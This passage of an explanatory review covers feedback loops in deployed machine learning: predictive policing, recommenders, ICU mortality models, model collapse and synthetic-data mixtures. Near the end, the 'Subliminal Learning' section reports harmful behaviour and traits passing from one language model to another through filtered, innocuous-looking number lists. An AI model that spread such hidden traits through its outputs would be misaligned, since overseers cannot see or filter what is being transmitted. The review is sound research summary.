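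The choice of crime matters more. As Lum and Isaac recount in The Appeal's *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*, the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called their study "hypothetical" because Oakland did not use the software and the algorithm isn't typically used for drug crimes. Brantingham and colleagues, who looked for biased arrests in a Los Angeles field trial, point out that most such systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary. Any loop would then concentrate patrols in the places from which residents call the police. Lum replies that reports are uneven too, because communities differ in how often they call. This is a good argument that the data are biased, but uneven reporting creates a loop only if patrols change who calls. The Oakland simulation is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop for burglary.

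### Policing methods compared in Baltimore

More recently, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) combined crimes that patrols discover with crimes that residents report. It used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in the city from 1 January 2019. The study compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever past crime was densest. One version of hot-spot policing used the last month of records, and another used a year or more.

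Each day, the algorithm allocated officers to neighbourhoods, and the simulation then determined which of that day's crimes became known. Each officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting any given crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75 per cent chance and three had an 87.5 per cent chance. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes. Known crimes entered the data for the next day's forecast. Semsar and colleagues ran eight settings 20 times each, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents reported crimes, and whether the simulation covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

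PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, and it had the smallest average gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But its allocation of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month version of hot-spot policing and three for the long-memory version. By the last day, the long-memory version was the most accurate in six settings. A police department that compared the methods for only a few weeks could easily choose one whose advantage was already shrinking. The urn model also predicts slower change when a method uses more history, because old records dilute new ones.

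The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, it shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and the mostly White neighbourhoods of Mount Vernon and Canton were among those it over-policed most often. Different algorithms often favoured different neighbourhoods in Baltimore even when they used the same records, whereas HRDAG had argued that any reasonable model would make very similar predictions from the Oakland records.

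These trends do not isolate the effect of the feedback loop. Patrols influenced the records in every setting, so Semsar and colleagues had no run in which the algorithms learned from the same crimes without feedback. Real crime also moved around the city during the 300 days. They did not extend the simulation because longer runs would make this movement harder to separate from the loop's effect.

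A 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues, which Semsar and colleagues describe, did include a control run. Chapman's team scattered synthetic crimes at random and sent police to the ten areas that PredPol ranked highest. After 48 days, hot spots had appeared, although no area was more dangerous than another. Without the feedback, none formed. This is better evidence that the loop can concentrate patrols, though only for a city that differs from any real one.

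Semsar and colleagues also treat the city's database as a complete list of crimes, so any bias already in it counts as truth. The policing simulation in *FairSense* avoids this by generating all the crimes and then determining which ones the police discover. Like the urn model, the Baltimore study leaves out deterrence, which would probably weaken the loop. It also leaves out officers' extra vigilance in areas that the model marks as risky, which would strengthen the loop.

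### Recommenders that retrain on users' choices

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, so they knew exactly how much each user would enjoy each item. Each round, they added ten new items to the catalogue, and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. An item's appeal was the enjoyment the user expected from it, multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n was the item's position on the list. This factor is 0.16 for the tenth item, so a user would pick it over the first only if they expected to enjoy it more than six times as much. The users' tastes never changed, which makes the loop direct.

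Chaney and colleagues compared two training schedules and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Under single training, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, the system trained once, and the simulation ran for another 50 rounds. Under repeated training, the start-up period lasted ten rounds and the system retrained in each of the remaining 90. (The paper also mentions 1,000 intervals, but both schedules add up to 100.)

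Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items and share 20, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should enjoy the same things. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap that an ideal recommender, with full knowledge of everyone's tastes, would have produced.

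When the system was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated training, it kept rising under all four realistic recommendation methods, without a matching gain in utility (how much users enjoyed what they chose). Among randomly paired users, ranking by popularity increased similarity most, and matching items to users by their attributes increased it least. The paper plots these effects but doesn't state their sizes.

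The word "decreases" in the title overstates the average result, since utility only failed to rise. Users with lower utility tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, but this correlation doesn't prove that the overlap caused the lower utility. Someone with unusual tastes might get both poor recommendations and the same popular items as everyone else.

The comparison of schedules is also flawed because the system that retrained had only ten rounds of data free of its influence, while the system that trained once had 50. Some of the extra similarity could come from having less of this data rather than from the number of retrainings. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for simulating recommenders, includes a version of the experiment with both training modes, which makes such assumptions easier to vary. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the training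 data could raise utility and reduce similarity at the same time.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started instead with real ratings from MovieLens 1M, a dataset of 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, gave every user a list, and assumed that users were more likely to pick films near the top. They generated a simulated rating for the chosen film and added it to the user's profile. They tested three recommenders: one that suggests the most popular films, one that looks for users with similar ratings, and Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns hidden features of users and films.

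The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three methods, most steeply under BPR. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's recommendations fell. The paper again plots these effects without giving figures, but its formula indicates how fast the data could change. If recommended films exceed the average popularity in the data by θ, then adding K ratings to D existing ones raises the average by θ × K/(D + K). With one new film per user per round, K/(D + K) starts at 0.6 per cent. After 20 rounds, simulated ratings would make up only about 11 per cent of the data. The derivation assumes that θ is positive, so it shows only that a recommender which already favours popular films will amplify that preference.

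Women made up 28 per cent of the users and supplied 25 per cent of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres changed more in women's profiles than in men's. The two groups also became more alike, mainly because women's profiles moved towards the initial average of the whole population, which men dominated. Mansoury and colleagues conclude that the loop affects the minority group more severely.

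Part of that difference may arise because women started with shorter profiles, averaging 144 ratings to men's 174. Twenty added films amount to 14 per cent of the average woman's original profile and 11 per cent of the average man's, so they would shift women's profiles more even if the recommender treated everyone identically. Comparing men and women with equally long profiles would separate this effect from any difference in how the recommender treats them.

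The simulation changes users' profiles but not their tastes, as Mansoury and colleagues make clear, and no users join or leave. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens, the source of the starting data, is itself a recommendation site, so its ratings already reflect earlier recommendations.

### False alarms that become deaths

The best-known hospital simulation, in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), shows how a wrong prediction of death can cause the death it predicts. It uses 31,269 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. About 10 per cent of the patients died. Under the simulation's response rule, doctors who trust a false alarm give palliative care instead of treatment, so a patient who would have lived dies and the hospital records a death. Patients whose deaths the model misses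 are assumed to die even with treatment, so their labels don't change. The feedback loop is hidden, as it is with the readmission model.

Adam and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the model began with a false positive rate of 20 per cent. After each update, they reset the threshold to restore that rate on the recorded data. They then measured the true rate on test patients whose labels the model had not influenced. With a logistic regression, which adds up the patient's weighted measurements, the true false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates while AUC stayed level.

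A small calculation shows how the false-positive rate can rise while the AUC stays the same. Out of 900 patients who would survive, the model wrongly flags 180, and if doctors follow every alarm, all 180 die. That leaves 720 recorded survivors. To restore a rate of 20 per cent among them, the new threshold must flag 144. In the next group of 900 similar patients, the model therefore flags 180 + 144 = 324, a true rate of 36 per cent. Further rounds raise it to 49 and then 59 per cent. The model ranks patients in the same order throughout, so its AUC does not change. In the actual simulation, the original training data also helped to set the threshold, which slowed the rise.

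The same calculation shows why doctors' scepticism helps. If they follow a share t of the alarms, chosen at random, the true rate after each update is 0.2 + 0.8t × the previous rate, so the loop gain is 0.8t. The rate climbs towards 100 per cent if t = 1, but settles at 71 per cent if t = 0.9 and at 33 per cent if t = 0.5.

Adam and colleagues likewise found that scepticism greatly reduced the effect. They tried blind trust and constant levels of trust from 50 to 90 per cent, and gave the doctors their own false positive rates of 1 to 20 per cent. The model's initial rate mattered much more than the doctors'. They also tried letting trust fall whenever the model's false positive rate rose on the original, uncorrupted data. This slowed the rise for XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, but not for a random forest, which averages many separate trees. The random forest's threshold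 rose so much that it produced fewer false positives on the original data, so the simulated doctors trusted it more.

The update schedule made a large difference too:

| Update schedule | Effect on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| One small adjustment using only the latest data | Largest rise |
| Complete refit on the past year only | Among the largest rises |
| One small adjustment using all data since deployment, without the original training data | Sharp rise at first, then close to a complete refit on all data |
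| One small adjustment using all data, including the original training data | Among the smallest rises |
| Complete refit on all data | Among the smallest rises |

Earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended refitting the model on the past year's data, because that adapts it fastest to changes in, for example, the hospital's record system. Fast adaptation helps when concept drift has outside causes, but it also makes the model absorb its own errors faster.

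Adam and colleagues also found that a model that is never updated can outperform one that learns from corrupted labels. In later years, a random forest trained only on data from 1996 and 1997 had a higher AUC than one retrained with the feedback loop, but a much lower AUC than one retrained without it. The AUC that stayed level came from a different type of model, so the damage shows up in AUC in some cases but not all.

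Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, and it is an extreme one. With blind trust and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, deaths rise from 100 to 280 per 1,000 patients in the first round, an increase no intensive-care unit would overlook. The comparison of schedules is therefore more useful than the speed of the decline.

They also tested ways of cleaning the data before an update. The best was to drop every patient the model had flagged, which worked almost as well as removing exactly the corrupted labels. However, dropping these patients raised AUC even without a feedback loop, so part of the benefit may be specific to this dataset.

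### Error amplification

Two years later, the same team named the process error amplification and studied what makes it faster. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a process in which a model's errors corrupt future labels and updates reinforce the errors, until the model predicts its own outputs instead of the outcome of interest. The team used the intensive-care data again, this time with neural networks, and added datasets on income and credit risk.

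The initial threshold affects how well a model performs after later updates. Teams often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of positives the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the intensive-care data, this gave a false positive rate of 19 per cent. A threshold with a rate of 9 per cent scored slightly worse at first but led to a better AUC on average after the first few years of updates. Larger networks also deteriorated more, especially when the initial false positive rate was 20 per cent, because they can fit wrong labels more closely.

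Another experiment compared two ways of reducing the errors that enter the data. If a model wrongly flags 20 per cent of survivors and doctors catch half of these errors at random, about as many wrong labels enter the data as with a stricter model that wrongly flags 10 per cent, with no errors caught. But the stricter model deteriorated considerably more. Raising the threshold removes only the errors close to it and leaves all the survivors to whom the model gave the highest risk. Doctors who catch errors at random also catch some of the errors among these high-risk patients.

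Hospitals often first test a model in a silent trial, running it on current patients but hiding its predictions from staff. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial can't detect error amplification, because predictions can't change outcomes if nobody sees them. They exclude cases where a correct warning prevents a death, because they regard these as a different phenomenon that needs different methods.

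### Warnings that prevent deaths

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about what happens when a hospital model's warnings are correct. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. In their simulations, the model mostly works as intended. It warns that a patient may die, doctors act, and the patient lives. The hospital then has a record of a patient who looked likely to die but survived. Vaid and colleagues call any change in a recorded outcome caused by a deployed model a label inversion.

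They used records of 130,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. To simulate retraining, they divided the data into ten periods, and in each period they deployed a model, inverted some labels and trained again. They varied the effective intervention rate, which is the share of true alarms that prevent the outcome, from 0 to 75 per cent. After every update, they reset the threshold so that the model caught 90 per cent of recorded deaths.

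The preprint reports that, at an effective intervention rate of only 5 per cent, one retraining cut AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model raised false alarms for 73 per cent of survivors instead of 56 per cent. False alarms rose even though the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, because a model that separates survivors from deaths less well must flag more survivors to catch the same 90 per cent of deaths.

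These are large drops for so few successful warnings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model catches 90 of them. If 5 per cent of those alarms prevent a death, only four or five labels change. But the reported runs also include neglect, in which 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe suffer the bad outcome because they get less attention. At a specificity of 0.44, that adds about four deaths among the 900 patients who would otherwise survive. These label changes probably do more damage than those from successful warnings, because they record deaths for patients who look healthy.

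The results at higher intervention rates also suggest that prevented deaths are only part of the explanation. Average specificity over all rounds fell from 0.60 with no intervention to 0.48 at a rate of 5 per cent, but only to 0.41 at 50 per cent. This fits poorly with the preprint's statement that the loss is directly proportional to how much doctors use the model and how well it works. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs the model with no or minimal neglect, but the headline figures combine both errors.

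In a second scenario, using one model changes the labels on which another is trained. Mount Sinai uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and later trains a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If using the kidney model prevents some of these injuries, it also prevents some of the deaths. An effective intervention rate of 5 per cent inverted 18 death labels, and a rate of 50 per cent inverted 185.

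The mortality model's AUC fell from 0.86 to no lower than 0.83, while its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the 5 per cent rate and to 0.54 at 50 per cent. The influence runs only one way, so it becomes a loop only if the mortality model later affects kidney injuries or their records. A team could build its first mortality model carefully and still end up with labels that someone else's model has changed.

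Vaid and colleagues also simulated the two models in use at the same time, without retraining. When doctors act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other prediction may no longer apply. When doctors acted on 10 per cent of predictions, 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions became invalid; at 75 per cent, 5,841 did. The researchers suggest reissuing every prediction after a change in treatment.

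The remedies tested for retraining worked only partly. One gave the model an extra input recording whether doctors had acted on a prediction for that patient. Another excluded patients from the training data if doctors had acted. In the retraining scenario, the remedies mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve (which reflects how many of the model's alarms are correct) but not specificity. In the scenario with two successive models, they helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

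Both remedies require the hospital to know which predictions doctors acted on. Without a record of this, it may have to drop every flagged patient from its data, which leaves few examples of the outcome it wants to predict. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking the people predictions affect.

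### Opposite errors in 1,000 patients

The two label errors push a retrained model in opposite directions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die under ordinary care, and the model flags 80 of those 100, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. In one scenario, 10 per cent of the false alarms lead to a death, and in the other, 10 per cent of the true alarms prevent a death.

| | Predictions change nothing | 10% of false alarms cause a death | 10% of true alarms prevent a death |
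|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that change | 0 | 18 survivals become deaths | 8 deaths become survivals |
| Recorded deaths among 260 flagged patients | 80 | 98 | 72 |
| Recorded deaths among 740 other patients | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent false alarms | 180 | 162 | 188 |
| Risk that retraining learns for flagged patients | 30.8% | 37.7% | 27.7% |

Retraining raises the estimated risk in the self-fulfilling case and lowers it in the self-defeating one. In the records, 18 of the harmful model's mistakes appear as correct predictions, and 8 of the helpful model's successes appear as false alarms.

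Both errors can occur in the same hospital. If 18 false alarms cause deaths and 18 true alarms prevent them, the hospital again records 80 deaths among flagged patients. Total deaths and the learned average risk are the same as if the model had changed nothing, although it changed the outcomes of 36 patients. The errors cancel in individual risk estimates only if the model cannot distinguish the two groups of patients. Otherwise, retraining raises the estimated risk for patients like those harmed and lowers it for patients like those saved.

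### Assumed and measured responses

Adam et al. and Vaid et al. both used records from the same Boston hospital to retrain models that predict death in intensive care. Their models learned opposite patterns because the researchers chose opposite response rules. More patients, rounds or random seeds would make each result more precise, but would not show which rule describes the hospital. Likewise, simulating more days in Baltimore can't show how much crime a patrol deters, and the MovieLens ratings don't show how often people would have followed the recommendations that Mansoury et al. simulated.

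Measuring the response before simulating can reduce this weakness. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) did this in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment into clinical practice* for CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. Of the effective intervention rates the team simulated, 10 per cent came closest to what they observed.

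With response rates informed by these observations, Colacci and colleagues found that any one retraining changed AUC by less than 2 per cent, though the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues had found a drop of nearly 10 per cent after one retraining at half that intervention rate. The two studies differ in patients, outcomes and models, and what the larger estimate neglected may explain some of the gap. The Toronto result is the better guide to that hospital, but it still depends on the reviewers' judgement of whether an alert was the reason a patient did not deteriorate, which no chart can confirm.

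## Experiments that retrain models on model outputs

The hospital and policing simulations had to assume how people respond to predictions. Experiments in which a model's outputs become training data don't need that assumption, so researchers can study the loop by retraining real models. They simulate only the deployment, by choosing how much model output enters the next dataset and what happens to the older data. Differences in those two choices explain many of the disagreements in this literature.

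### Models that label their own training data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) uses the example of a website where users tag some photos themselves and let a model tag the rest. The dataset starts with only human labels. Each round adds m examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the latest model, and the researchers then train a new model on all the data collected so far. The model influences the tags but not which photos people take.

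The researchers track a bias statistic, such as the share of photos tagged "dog", and compare the model's predictions with the original human labels. The result depends on how faithfully each new model reproduces the statistic in its own training data. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated to within δ if, whatever the labels are, the model's predictions differ from them on this statistic by at most δ on average. (Ordinary calibration compares predicted probabilities with outcomes.) If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the bias after any number of rounds is at most

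(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is δ, the bias that one training run can add, multiplied by the number of new examples per human-labelled example. If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points when the model supplies half of the new labels and 10 points when it supplies 80 per cent. There is no limit when the model supplies all of them. The formula matches the one for an error repeated every round, with the model's share of new labels as the loop gain.

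A model that samples its answers keeps δ small. Suppose a set of photos shows hospital workers who could be either nurses or doctors, and people have tagged 70 per cent of them "nurse" and the rest "doctor". The dataset starts with 1,000 photos tagged by people, and each round adds 100 more tagged by people and 400 tagged by a model. If the model always gives its top answer, it tags every new photo "nurse", and the share of nurses in the data rises to 78 per cent after one round and 87 per cent after five, and approaches 94 per cent. If the model samples, it tags 70 per cent of new photos "nurse", so the share stays near 70 per cent. However, sampling is less accurate on individual photos. A sampled answer is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70 per cent for the top answer.

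Earlier research had found that image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to behave like samplers, even though they give only their top answer: they spread their answers over hard-to-distinguish images in about the same proportions as the training labels. Taori and Hashimoto tested this with small images in ten categories, where half of the images showed dogs. They began with 50,000 images and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of predictions that were "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80 per cent of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 per cent respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the growing bias. The bias grew more when the researchers trained each model on a random 50,000 of the accumulated images.

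A harder task produced a much larger bias. In photos of activities such as cooking, where people had labelled about 70 per cent of the subjects female, the first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds of retraining, this rose to 97 per cent when most of the labels were model-made and 95 per cent when half were. Most of this distortion therefore came from the first training run, before any feedback. For activities with mostly male subjects, predictions became more male.

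Taori and Hashimoto also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences, and compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, while beam search looks for the most probable sentence. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per output, a rough measure of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search figure exceeded the theoretical limit the researchers had calculated from the first model's error alone.

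The loop does not always make text more offensive. Of the human-written sentences, 23 per cent were toxic, compared with 14.5 per cent of the first models' outputs. Retraining with beam search lowered the models' figure to 11.5 per cent, further from the human one, and retraining with sampling left it unchanged. Training the beam-search model for five times as long made it behave more like a sampler and cut the final number of quotation marks to 0.8, but it also made the model far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of the five-word sequences in its output now appeared in the training data.

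### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in generative models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often has little variety. They name three causes: a finite sample can miss rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

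They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They then trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

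Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher than the first, though still lower than that of a model with no fine-tuning. When each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance degraded only slightly. Later generations produced more sequences to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also more that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

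Beam search probably contributed to these results, since it also increased repetition in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. However, it does not fully explain them, because when Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment.

### How a bell curve loses its variance

The simplest example of collapse is a one-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, repeatedly refitted to its own samples. In each round, a program draws n numbers from the current curve and uses their mean and variance for the next one. The new variance equals the old one multiplied by a random factor that averages exactly 1.

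The variance still tends to zero, because percentage gains and losses of equal size do not cancel out. If one round multiplies the variance by 1.5 and the next by 0.5, 75 per cent of it remains. After ten such pairs of rounds, less than 6 per cent remains. The average over many runs stays at the starting value only because a few runs have very large variances.

The variance shrinks more slowly when samples are larger. With 100 numbers per round, the median variance falls to about 36 per cent of its starting value after 100 rounds and to below 1 per cent after 500. With 10,000 numbers per round, the same decline takes about a hundred times as long. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the chance of the standard deviation still exceeding ε after k rounds is at most (σ₀/ε) × e^(−k/(4n − 1)), where σ₀ is its starting value and n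 is the number of samples per round. For n = 100, this bound means that a run has at least a 95 per cent chance of having lost nine tenths of its standard deviation after about 2,100 rounds.

They also studied a model that only reproduces word frequencies. A word that occurs λ times in the original text has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. For a word that occurs ten times, this lower bound is 63 per cent after ten rounds and 10 per cent after 100. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds. Rare words therefore disappear first, while a test dominated by common words shows little change.

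These rates assume that the program samples without favouring likely outputs. If each round's samples have only 90 per cent of the curve's variance, less than 1 per cent of the original variance is left after 44 rounds, however many samples the program draws. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports a rapid collapse of this kind with 10,000 samples per round. Commercial language models often favour likely outputs too, so results for unbiased sampling probably understate how quickly their text would lose variety in a closed loop.

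### Keeping the original data

In their first setting, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original text after one generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all earlier data and adding each new batch of model output. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose with each generation when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

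The accumulating dataset was also larger, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore tested a fully synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate, and performance still declined, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the TinyStories collection, so the experiment's "real" data were also model output. The experiment shows that keeping the original dataset helps maintain later models' performance, but not how well those models preserve the variety of human writing.

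Results varied more for other kinds of data. For a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds. For a model that generates faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept major features, such as gender, but the model seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use linear regression to explain the difference. Each model labels the same inputs for the next model, with fresh random noise added to the labels. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error, and that first model is trained only on real data.

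| Data used in each round | Round 10 | Round 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic batch | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Synthetic data only, growing by one batch per round | 2.9 | 5.2 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| Original data plus all synthetic batches | 1.55 | 1.63 | Approaches 1.64 |

When data accumulate, the batch added in round i is 1/i of the dataset, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

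The theorem guarantees that the error stays bounded, but not that adding synthetic data improves the model. After ten rounds, the dataset is ten times its original size and the model's error is 55 per cent higher. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to roughly a tenth of its original value.

### Disagreement over definitions and mixtures

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about how to define it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment with a face generator, a standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues, looking at the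 same chart, said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

The Gaussian example contains a similar confusion. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance vanishes and that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because variance is lost. In any single run the mean eventually settles, as Suresh and colleagues show, because its steps shrink along with the variance. The expected distance still keeps growing because of increasingly rare runs in which the variance became very large.

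Schaeffer, who also worked with Gerstgrasser on the 2024 paper, and his colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions. In practice, existing internet data remains available after a model is trained, and developers keep increasing the quantity and quality of their data. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases, which would disproportionately harm smaller groups of people. They also calculate that, in a simple model of resampling, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. That calculation assumes unbiased sampling, so it has little bearing on systems that favour likely outputs.

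Other studies find lasting harm from small amounts of synthetic data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the "strong model collapse" result of Dohmatob and colleagues, in which even a small share of synthetic data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that a share as small as 0.1 per cent can halt improvement.

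This is compatible with a bounded error. Suppose someone estimates an average from data in which 1 per cent of the values are 10 units too high. Even with unlimited data, the estimate will be 0.1 units too high. If the share is 0.1 per cent, the remaining error is 0.01 units, which may be too small to matter. The size of the remaining error is therefore the useful quantity, and it depends on how wrong the synthetic data are as well as on their share.

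The largest test of realistic mixtures is more favourable to synthetic data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages rephrased by a model, and textbook-style chapters written by a model from outlines. At large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such advantage.

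Training on textbook-style text alone led to notably higher error. A mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds did worse than web text. Rephrased pages probably did better because each one retains information from a human source. Part of their advantage may also come from cleaning, since Kang and colleagues compared them with unfiltered web text. The experiment covered only one round of training on synthetic data, so it did not test whether the benefit would survive repeated rounds.

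Work from 2026 has made the conditions more specific without settling the dispute. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists earlier findings that training on mixtures does significant harm, avoids collapse completely, or even helps. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. This standard is stricter than bounded error, and under it the accumulating regression in the table has collapsed too.

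### Losses that an average can hide

Early collapse is hard to notice because overall performance can improve while it worsens for a minority. If accuracy rises by 1 point for 90 per cent of people and falls by 5 points for the other 10 per cent, average accuracy still rises by 0.4 points. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained successive generations of models on earlier models' outputs and measured the results by group. Accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline, even when the first dataset was unbiased. Choosing training batches that represented the groups reduced the unfairness. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, which scraped data often do not record.

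A medical experiment found a small bias after one round of retraining on model outputs. In *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord*, Karthik, Bédard and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline the spinal cord in MRI scans from 75 sites. The original training outlines came from several experts and older models, with manual corrections. The team then used the new model to outline the whole training set again, and trained a second model on those outlines without correcting them.

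On scans of 49 healthy people, the second model underestimated the cord's cross-sectional area on all six types of MRI image, and its measurements varied slightly more between types. The team saw no collapse, but one round of retraining is a weak test for it. They suggest that disagreements in the original outlines had made the first model more robust, and that smoothing them out led the second to draw the cord too small. Doctors use this area to monitor cord shrinkage in multiple sclerosis, so a model update that lowers every measurement could look like disease progression. In normal use, the team's staff check the model's outlines and correct the bad ones before retraining, so the experiment shows what can happen without that step.

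### Traits in apparently unrelated data

Filtering a model's outputs by content may not prevent them from passing its traits to a model trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. In a similar experiment, a model trained on filtered numbers from a model that had learned harmful behaviour picked up some of that behaviour.

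The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carried patterns specific to one network's parameters rather than a message that any model could decode. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if two models start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the first model's outputs cannot move the second away from the first, whatever the inputs are. The experiments used only data from a single model, with no human text, so they do not show how strong the effect would be in a web-scale corpus. The effect matters most to developers who fine-tune successive versions from the same base model, a common form of retraining.

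### Recognising model output in a corpus

Developers worried about this loop long before chatbots. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they feared their system would learn from its own output on the web. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues described the method in 2011. A translation system has several candidate translations of similar quality for each sentence. A secret rule turns the words of each candidate into a string of ones and zeros, and the system tends to choose candidates with more ones. In ordinary text, about half the digits are ones, so an excess suggests that the system produced the text.

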